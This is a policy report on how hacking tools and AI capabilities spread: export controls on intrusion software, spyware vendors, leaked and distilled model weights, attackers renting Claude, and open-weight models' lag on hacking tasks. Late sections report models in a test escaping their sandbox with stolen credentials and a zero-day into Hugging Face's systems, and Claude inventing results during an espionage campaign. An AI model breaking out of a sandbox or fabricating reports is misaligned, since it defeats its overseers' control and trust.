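The supply of experts is a better guide to who can build exploits without help. Ablon and Bogart report estimates that between 300 and 3,000 people worldwide could write exploits of the highest quality in 2017. If that is even roughly right, most of the new commands could not have had many of these experts and would have had to buy their tools or rely on known flaws. The number of states with cyber commands therefore probably grew much faster than the number able to build their own exploits.

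## What export controls on intrusion software achieved

When a government buys hacking tools from a company, the law is easiest to apply at the point of sale. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have acquired commercial hacking tools. Governments began requiring export licenses for this trade in 2013, so there is more than a decade of experience for testing the third prediction, that legal controls slow the spread of tools but do not stop it.

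### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a voluntary agreement among 42 states on which arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to place under export control. Its members keep a separate list for each category and change the lists only by consensus. The lists have no legal force until a member writes them into its own law, and each member then decides which sales to license. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, notes that the arrangement covers only the transfer of listed items, not their development, possession or use.

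Suppose a company in Milan wants to sell a phone-hacking system to the interior ministry of a country outside the EU. It applies to the Italian licensing authority and describes the system, its value, the buyer and the intended use. No other member can veto the sale. If Italy refuses, it tells the other members, but they can still license similar sales by their own companies.

Wassenaar members have agreed to recommend that officials reviewing arms exports consider whether the buyer might use the goods to violate human rights, but they have no such recommendation for dual-use goods. EU law partly fills this gap by requiring member states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer's army or security forces might use the item for internal repression. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) point out in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, written for the Stockholm peace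 research institute SIPRI, that a sale to a private company that hacks on a government's behalf might escape this check.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still listed Russia as a participant in December 2025, so Russia can block any change to the lists. The explanatory text for the EU's 2025 control list, reproduced in KPMG (2025), describes Russia's behaviour as an obstacle to agreement. Operation Zero, the broker that bought Trenchant's stolen exploits, is also based in Russia, so membership does not mean that a state restrains its own sellers.

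Israel and China are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. At least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the EU, including Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, still apply either the Wassenaar or the EU dual-use list. But Korzak finds that Israel's controls on intrusion software are looser than the ones Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. A company that dislikes its home country's rules can also move its offices to a country with looser ones.

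### The 2013 entry

After the Arab Spring, evidence emerged that Western companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team had supplied spyware to governments that used it against their critics. Wassenaar members responded in 2013 by adding two kinds of technology to the dual-use list. The controls on systems for monitoring internet traffic caused little argument, but people disputed those on items related to intrusion software for years.

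The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) sets two conditions for intrusion software. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as a browser's sandbox. It must also extract or change data, or alter the normal course of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. An exploit that escapes Firefox's sandbox and runs the attacker's code meets both conditions, as does a program that hides from antivirus software while it copies messages. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking a lost laptop.

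Members did not put intrusion software itself under control. They controlled the equipment, software and knowledge around it:

| Item | What needs a licence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | A server that a vendor sells for infecting phones |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed for the same purposes | The program with which an operator directs the infected phones |
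| 4.D.1.a | Software specially designed to develop or produce the items above | A vendor's own tool for building that program |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using the items above | Technical instructions for building the server |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Detailed technical instructions for writing an exploit |

Secondary sources sometimes get these numbers wrong. Bromley and Brockmann cite 4.D.1 and 4.E.5 for spyware in one place, and 4.D.1 and 4.E.1.c in another. The software for running spyware is item 4.D.4 in both the 2022 list and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2015) edition, and neither has an item 4.E.5.

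A control on intrusion software itself would, absurdly, have applied to a traveller crossing a border with an infected phone and to an antivirus company sending a malware sample to its laboratory abroad. But leaving intrusion software out made it unclear whether selling an exploit on its own requires a licence. An exploit is intrusion software, so on a literal reading a broker can sell the code abroad without a licence and needs one only to explain how to write it. Some governments nevertheless hold that the entry covers sales of exploits, and an exploit company told Bromley and Brockmann the same.

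Unlike neighbouring entries, the entry also has no numerical threshold. The general entry for computers covered machines above 8 "weighted teraflops" in the 2015 edition and above 70 in 2022, so an exporter can calculate whether a machine is covered. The scope of the intrusion software entry depends instead on what "specially designed" means. The digital rights organisation Access Now studied sales brochures and technical documents in 2015 and concluded that the entry applied only to a narrow set of systems marketed for intelligence work, but many American security researchers thought it applied to their daily work.

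### The American dispute

The EU added the entry to its own control list in 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to do the same. The rule would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and officials would by default have refused licences for products that contained or supported zero-day exploits.

Researchers objected that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. For example, an American who finds a flaw in a German company's product can report it most convincingly by sending the company a working exploit and explaining how it works, but the explanation is technology for developing intrusion software. Under the draft, the researcher might have had to wait for a licence while the flaw stayed unfixed. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office as an export, so a company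 with an international security team might have needed licences for its own meetings. Penetration testing companies, which simulate attacks on clients' systems to find weaknesses, had similar worries.

Some of this harm was real. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo contest in which researchers break into phones for prizes, because complying with Japan's version of the controls was legally difficult. But European states were already applying the same Wassenaar text without comparable protest. That suggests that the breadth of the American draft caused much of the trouble, though European researchers may have paid less attention to the rules.

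The Commerce Department dropped the draft the same year, and American diplomats went back to Wassenaar to change the entry. The 2013 wording covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software and for "communication with" it, which could include programs that defenders use to study malware. Members replaced these words with "command and control". In 2017 they added a note exempting vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The second exemption covers sharing information about an attack with the people responsible for repairing the damage.

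The exemptions apply only to technology under items 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c, not to the systems and software under 4.A.5 and 4.D.4. They may also exclude a tester who writes an exploit to check a client's defences and has no flaw to report to a manufacturer afterwards. Companies were still complaining to Bromley and Brockmann about this uncertainty in 2026, when Britain's 2015 guidance was still the only national document devoted to the entry's scope.

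The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, eight years after agreeing to them. The Commerce Department's rule included a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most sales and exchanges without an application. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, or most sales to government bodies in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. It also does not cover exporters who have reason to know that somebody will use the item to break into a system without the owner's permission. Officials had found no definition that separated attackers' tools from defenders' tools, so the exception depends mainly on who the customer is and what the customer wants to do.

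### Sales that licensing stopped, and sales it did not

To call the controls even a limited success, one needs evidence that they stopped some sales. The best-known cases are Hacking Team and FinFisher.

Hacking Team, based in Milan, held a general licence from the Italian government that let it sell to many countries without applying each time. In July 2015 a hacker published the company's emails and contracts, which documented sales to repressive governments including Sudan's. Italy revoked the general licence the next spring, after which the company could still sell outside the EU but had to apply for each sale. In October 2025 Kaspersky traced spyware found in attacks on Russian targets to Memento Labs, Hacking Team's successor.

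FinFisher, the Munich company behind the spyware that Gamma International had marketed, fared worse. In 2019 Reporters Without Borders and three other organisations filed a criminal complaint after researchers found its spyware on a website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. Germany had required licences for such exports since 2015 and had granted none. Prosecutors searched the company's offices in 2020, and it became insolvent in 2022. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

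If the prosecutors are right, the licence requirement did not prevent the sale to Turkey, but it gave them an offence to charge. A hacker and a group of campaigners started these two cases, so licensing officers deserve little credit for them.

Authorities also refuse licences when there has been no scandal. Bromley and Brockmann cite two Swiss court judgments from 2018, one about a refused export of software to Turkey and the other about telecommunications equipment for China. In many states the exporter can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show that the buyer was likely to use the product for a serious violation of human rights. That is harder to show for spyware than for weapons because the link between the product and the violation is less direct.

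Nobody can accurately count how many export licences governments have refused. Since January 2025 the EU has published figures on cyber-surveillance licences for 2022 and 2023, but only 14 member states supplied data. The figures do not show which products went where, or which government approved sales to a given country.

Governments can also use catch-all controls, which require a licence for goods that are not on a control list but whose expected use is a concern. According to SIPRI, states introduced them because lists cannot keep up with fast-moving technologies and some products fall just outside the technical thresholds. The EU's version for surveillance tools is Article 5 of its dual-use regulation, in force since 2021. Bromley and Brockmann found no report of any member state using it to require a licence, or of any company asking whether it needed one.

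Article 5 is hard to apply because an official has to establish that an item is specially designed for covert surveillance and that its buyer may intend it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The second condition is difficult to establish because buyers do not disclose such intentions. Britain widened its own catch-all control in 2022 and based it on the customer's identity. It covers unlisted goods that may be for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, and Britain added China to these destinations. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had applied the control to various kinds of surveillance technology, but described its use against spyware and exploits only as a possibility.

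The British approach is easier to enforce, but it does nothing to stop a friendly government from misusing what it buys. In 2023 a committee of the European Parliament found that several EU states had used Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, in violation of EU law.

### Spyware that never crosses a border

An export control applies when something crosses a border. Some vendors now keep the spyware on a server and let customers use it over the internet. If the company is in one country, the server in a second and the police officer using it in a third, it isn't obvious that anyone has exported anything. Governments disagree about who the exporter is, which step requires a licence, and whether using software without downloading it counts as an export. Bromley and Brockmann report that many states have published no guidance on these points, and that the EU was still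 working on common guidelines in early 2026.

The problem is greater with hackers for hire. A customer names a target, the hackers break in from their own country, and the customer receives only the stolen emails. No controlled item has to leave the hackers' computers. Wassenaar members do control technical assistance, such as training or consulting, when a customer needs it to develop or use a listed item, but routine support is exempt. Germany goes further and controls technical support for surveillance tools that companies have already exported. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that export law is the wrong way to regulate services and that other laws might work better. Switzerland, for example, regulates private security companies that work abroad.

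These gaps matter more as vendors replace products with services. Vendors also have commercial reasons to switch, because a customer who never holds the exploit cannot leak or resell it. A government that wants to stop tools from leaking might therefore prefer services run from remote servers, provided it can make vendors refuse the wrong customers. AI developers who offer only hosted access are in a similar position.

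### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody has measured how much the controls slowed the trade. Korzak argues that a proper assessment needs systematic data on applications, approvals and refusals, which governments have not collected in a usable form.

The EU applied the 2013 entry seven years before the United States did, but comparing European and American vendors' sales over that period is a poor way to measure the law's effect, because the two industries had different customers. European vendors sold widely to foreign governments, while a firm like Trenchant sold to the US government and its closest allies, buyers that a licensing officer would have had no good reason to refuse.

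The number of buyers is no better a measure of the controls' effect. It grew throughout this period, so the controls did not stop the spread, but demand was growing too. Without the controls, there might have been more buyers, or the same ones might have bought sooner.

Feldstein and Kot found that 56 of the 74 governments in their Carnegie Endowment study had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. Israel licenses these exports, so the sales were legal and its government could have refused them. A licensing system restrains sales only as far as the government running it wants, and that government may have diplomatic reasons to approve sales to objectionable customers.

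A refusal also matters less if a customer can find another vendor. It should delay a buyer most at the top of the market, where few companies can break into an updated phone without the owner clicking on anything. Lower down, a buyer might need only a few months to find a replacement. The suspected Russian group replaced Coruna with DarkSword within months, presumably without a licensing authority's approval for either. According to an article in Lawfare, governments probably can't do much to shape the legal market and may push the trade underground instead.

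On this evidence, the controls made business harder for a few European companies, mostly after others had exposed them. They probably also deterred companies from proposing some sales, but there is no record of those. The evidence supports the third prediction's claim that controls do not stop the spread much better than its claim that they slow it. It also excludes the largest leaks of hacking tools, EternalBlue and the Vault 7 archive, because the NSA and the CIA had not sold them to anyone.

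### Blacklisting NSO Group

The United States acted against NSO Group even though the Israeli government was willing to license the company's sales. On 3 November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group on its Entity List, together with Candiru, another Israeli spyware vendor, and one company each in Russia and Singapore. Unlike a normal export control, which limits what a company may sell, the Entity List limits what it may buy, because anyone who wants to supply it with American goods, software or technology needs a licence, which officials will usually refuse.

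The listing damaged NSO's business. Lenders and investors grew nervous, and in 2022 L3Harris, the parent company of Trenchant, dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in November 2021 that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. If that report is right, American pressure on one company may have restricted sales more than the Wassenaar entry had in eight years, although the worldwide scandal over Pegasus that summer was also putting pressure on Israel to limit sales.

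NSO survived anyway, and in 2025 it confirmed that a group of American investors had acquired it. Intellexa, another vendor, also kept operating after the US Treasury sanctioned its founder and several related companies in March 2024. In December 2025 Google's researchers reported that Intellexa was still buying and using zero-days.

These measures work best on companies that need American customers, suppliers or banks. NSO wanted all three, while Operation Zero, with no customers in NATO countries, had less to lose. The measures are also easy to reverse, because the administration that lists a company can remove it.

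### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to bring the whole market under common rules, including the brokers, the hackers for hire and the governments that buy from them. Twenty-five states endorsed its opening declaration. A second conference in Paris in April 2025 produced a code of practice for governments. The French Foreign Ministry counted 21 supporters at the launch. Romania, the United States, Finland, South Korea, Latvia and Belgium had joined by October, bringing the total to 27, according to the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025).

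The code is voluntary and non-binding. Its supporters agree to consider the risk of repression when they license an export, and to license sales only to a specific user for a lawful purpose. Some of its other commitments cover problems outside export law. The UK government's text lists commitments to exclude irresponsible vendors from government contracts, encourage companies to protect their tools better against accidental spread, and discourage former government hackers from using their skills irresponsibly. The last of these concerns people like Peter Williams, who went from Australian intelligence to Trenchant.

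Excluding vendors from contracts could be a strong measure, because governments are the main customers for legal spyware. If 27 of them refused to buy from vendors that also supplied repressive regimes, those vendors would have to choose between the two groups of customers. So far this is only an intention. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that the code has no mechanism for holding its supporters to account, and that many governments are unlikely to accept one for a capability they consider important to their security. She also credited the drafting of the code with getting several governments to discuss their use of these tools for the first time.

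The legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, makes a more basic objection. She argues that by defining responsible use, the process encourages governments to treat spyware as normal. The alternative would be a ban, which the governments now buying spyware are unlikely to accept. Some participants have a criticism that is harder to answer. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that they think Britain and France want to limit other states' access while promoting their own spyware industries.

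At the third conference, on 11 November 2026, 14 of the 43 governments present, including the United States, endorsed guidelines for companies. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but they face no penalties if they don't. Access Now had wanted more, including mandatory "kill switches" that would let a vendor disable a tool after selling it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, said there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to carry out either document (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Israel, India and Spain had not joined the process by July 2026.

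In 2025, the code's supporters expected AI to make hacking tools more available and harder to monitor. Licensing, blacklists and the Pall Mall guidelines all work only if governments can find the seller. A customer who writes their own exploits with a capable AI model needs a seller only for the model.

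## How AI capabilities have escaped their developers

AI capabilities can also leave their developer without being sold. People have posted model weights online without permission, an engineer stole documents about the machines used to train models, and rival firms have trained their own models on a stronger model's answers. Some developers have published their weights for anyone to download. Attackers have also used models through accounts, without obtaining a copy.

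### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those people had already downloaded. The programmer Georgi Gerganov soon wrote a program that ran the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. That July Meta itself published the next generation, Llama 2, under a licence that let almost anyone use it commercially.

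In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model named "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models.

Someone the developer had trusted with the file probably leaked each model. Coruna may have escaped in a similar way, since Google first saw a surveillance company's customer using it. But Coruna could still break into many phones when criminals got it, whereas neither leaked model was the best of its time. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 within two weeks of the LLaMA leak. The two model leaks are therefore weak evidence of how well developers guard their most valuable models.

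As of 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading closed developer. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. The CIA did not notice that its hacking tools had been stolen until WikiLeaks published the files. A state that quietly used a stolen model would run it on its own servers, leaving no copy on a victim's computer for anyone to compare with the original.

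Weights are at least harder to steal than exploits, because the files are so large. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes. A thief sending out 10 megabytes a second would need a little over three days to copy them, or almost 11 months if the developer limited the speed to 100 kilobytes a second. An exploit could be copied in moments at either speed. Size alone doesn't prevent theft, though, since the CIA's reviewers thought Schulte might have taken as much as 34 terabytes.

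### Insiders

The best-known insider case at an AI company concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. They described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Meanwhile he was negotiating with one Chinese start-up and founding another. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. The Justice Department indicted him in 2024, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

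Like Williams at Trenchant, Ding used access that his job gave him, and his employer took a long time to notice. But Williams sold finished tools that a buyer could use at once, while Ding took thousands of pages about how to build and run the machinery, which a company would still have needed chips, money and engineers to use. If Gilli and Gilli's argument about stolen aircraft designs applies here, such documents should help a capable rival somewhat and a weak one hardly at all.

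Similar disputes have reached the civil courts. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. Even engineers who take no files bring what they have learned to their next employer, including which training runs failed. California, where many of the leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Companies can therefore legally acquire much of the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli consider so hard to steal by hiring their competitors' engineers.

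### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends the teacher a large set of questions and tasks, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student assigns a high probability to each successive word of those answers. In the method's classic form, the developer also trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every alternative word, but a customer with hosted access usually sees only the chosen words. Answers that include the working are more useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, so that further training reinforces the better ones.

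AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when rivals do it without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American developers, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. Less than two weeks later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers.

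In April the White House accused China of stealing American AI companies' secrets on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two senators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). By September the figure was five times higher. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic covers seven Chinese labs and describes Alibaba's campaign as the largest of its kind it had measured.

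| Lab | Period or date of disclosure | Exchanges Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba, first count | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, second count | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period and 1.6 million in the second. Either the traffic grew quickly or Anthropic got better at recognising it.

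On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six firms, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four above. Their joint advisory (2026) describes distillation as the core of these firms' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. None of the six firms responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, according to Associated Press (2026). In July, American officials had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The ministry denied the copying and described distillation as common in both countries, according to its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's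 Question*.

There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax queried Claude on a large scale. Anthropic traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The logs are private, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account, but OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek from its own records.

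There is less evidence about how much the queries helped. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these firms' work, but scale and sophistication show only how much the firms hoped to gain. Some of the dates are also wrong, or at least confused. NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either model existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so.

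The dispute over Kimi K3 has a similar problem with dates. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't settle whether Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can be short. Moonshot's first opportunity to use Fable may also have come before 1 July. Freifeld reports that Anthropic had already disabled its latest Mythos and Fable models worldwide after a government order of 12 June, so some customers must have had them before then.

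A rough calculation suggests that distillation supplies only a small share of the text needed to train a model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the average exchange with Claude held 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of V3's total, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 0.002%. The exchanges are more valuable than these shares suggest, because a lab uses them at the end of training, when a little good material can greatly improve how a model reasons or uses tools. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. But the lab itself still has to supply the rest of the text, as well as the chips and engineering needed to train a base model worth improving.

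Distillation probably explains a good part of how quickly Chinese labs matched American models at reasoning and coding, but much less of how they built strong base models. Just Security claims only that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, which the evidence supports better than the agencies' word "core". Anthropic has an interest in the larger claim because it supports American controls on chip exports and argues that people mistake progress from distillation for proof that the controls have failed.

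Abilities that the labs had no chance to copy could help test whether copying explains their progress. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. If Chinese models soon hacked as well as Mythos Preview, their makers could not simply have copied that skill from it. The test is imperfect, because Anthropic also found that a model that learns general reasoning from a stronger one can improve at hacking or biology even when the exchanges contain little about either.

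The closest parallel to distillation among hacking tools is Buckeye's reconstruction of the NSA's tools, but the NSA probably could not see that happening. A distiller has to send every question to the developer's servers, so the developer can count the questions, close the accounts or change the answers. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. Closing accounts also has limits, because Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

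Distillation has also exposed the data of people outside the dispute, according to Anthropic. It says Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies, and that some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Jayaprakash (2026) reported the same accusation for Reuters.

### Deliberate release

AI developers have given away far more than thieves are known to have stolen from them. Meta was an early leader in publishing open-weight models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now publish many of the strongest ones. These companies release their models mostly for commercial reasons.

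Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in 2024 that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them cost it little. It also did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, and expected outside developers to improve whatever became the standard. Publishing weights also helps a newcomer attract users who have never heard of it, recruit researchers, and reassure foreign customers who would not send their data to servers in China. Customers can also supply the computing power themselves, which matters to a firm that has trouble buying chips.

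Governments also want open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them to smaller states as a hedge, because a foreign government can cut off hosted access within days but cannot take back a downloaded file. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that open weights also benefit researchers who want to inspect a model or adapt it to their needs.

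No state has deliberately published its best working exploits, since publication would lead to a patch and end their usefulness. The counterpart to releasing an AI model's weights openly therefore comes from the security industry. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that HD Moore began in 2003, helps companies test their defences, but criminals use it too. Its maintainers can argue that publication pushes people to install patches, because most of its exploits target flaws that makers have already patched. When a model's weights are released, however, defenders have no single fix to install.

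Releasing a model's weights also makes attacks harder to investigate because, as De Gregorio notes, it is difficult to trace an attack to the open-weight model that helped with it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. If so, Chinese companies have gained from giving their models away, in a way that the owner of a secret exploit could not.

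### Renting without copying

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale. They relay Anthropic's estimate that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at only a few decision points. The group succeeded against a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented results, so the operators had to check them.

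Most of the other software the attackers used was unsophisticated and open source, so the model's main contribution was the amount of work it could do at once. The attackers never had its weights. Their access resembled that of spyware customers whose vendors run the software for them from remote servers. But a spyware vendor has perhaps a few dozen customers and knows who they are, while an AI developer has millions, some of whom are using somebody else's account. In one of the criminal cases Anthropic described in September 2026, the intruders stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others.

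Anthropic found that by August 2026 the methods of the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Nine months is well within Schneier's range of a few years, but the order does not fit his prediction that tools pass from states to criminals. Criminals can open an account on the same day as states, and in August 2025, three months before the disclosure, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

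One group in the September report combined this route with the trade in exploits. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and counted more than 20 organisations among its targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its tools included DarkSword, the iPhone exploit chain that Google had traced to several other users. When security products began to detect the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Smeets expected only large programmes to keep replacing tools that stopped working, but here a rented model did much of the rebuilding. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in any of the cyber operations it described.

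A developer that hosts its model keeps some control over misuse, which the NSA lacked after the Shadow Brokers' leak. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked for, close their accounts and warn the victims. Because it could see their requests, we know much more about these operations than about Buckeye's, although nearly all of the information comes from Anthropic's reports on its own product. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

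### How well developers guard the weights

The most detailed public study of how to protect model weights is a 2024 report by RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal them, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen passwords. Others include bribing or threatening employees, entering a building, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and attacks specific to AI. RAND sorted its recommended measures into five security levels according to the attacker they should stop.

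| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | One person, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten people, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state services, in routine operations | About 100 people, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, up to $1 billion |

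RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely guarded systems, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for insider threats. It thought reaching the fifth security level would take years of work and help from governments. De Gregorio notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to the third level.

By this scale, the CIA should have been aiming for level five, but Schulte got past its defenses as a level-three attacker. The reviewers blamed shared passwords and missing monitoring, which money alone does not fix, so a company's security budget is a poor guide to how safe its model weights are.

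Companies publish little that would let an outsider place them on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4, including by limiting how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. The measures were meant to stop criminals and most other thieves without state backing, but not the most sophisticated state attackers or some insiders. That is roughly level three, based on the company's description of its aim rather than an outside assessment of whether it succeeded.

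An accident in July 2026 reflects less well on security at OpenAI, another leading developer. The company was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got hold of credentials, discovered a zero-day and ended up inside another company's live systems, those of Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation rather than any intention on the models' part. The models did not take any weights, and a test environment may be less secure than the systems where a company stores its weights. Still, a company that wrongly believes one system is isolated may be wrong about others, and a state trying to steal weights would look for that kind of mistake.

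## How far open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking tasks

Someone who can't steal a leading model's weights can wait until a company releases the weights of one that is about as good. Several organisations measured that wait in 2026, and for hacking most of their estimates fall between four and seven months.

### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests. They take the best open-weight model's score and count how many days earlier a closed model first scored at least as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for general ability, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score.

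By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better one, and then it drops. Counting only to the open model's release measures how quickly its developers caught up. If the count runs to today instead, it measures how old the best freely available ability is, and the result can be months longer.

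How much weaker an open model is depends on both its lag in months and how fast the best models are improving. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they complete with 50% success, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. It puts GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 5.7 months behind the closed models. The best models' task length was also doubling every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could manage tasks about half as long as theirs. If the doubling time fell to three months, a model with the same lag would manage tasks only about a quarter as long.

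Researchers also have to decide which date to use for a closed model. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lag measured from the limited release of Mythos Preview is therefore longer than one measured from the release of the first comparable public model.

On general ability, Raschka found that the main open-weight models he lists trailed closed ones by 64 to 175 days at release. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked near ten months around December 2024 and has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months.

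### The estimates for hacking

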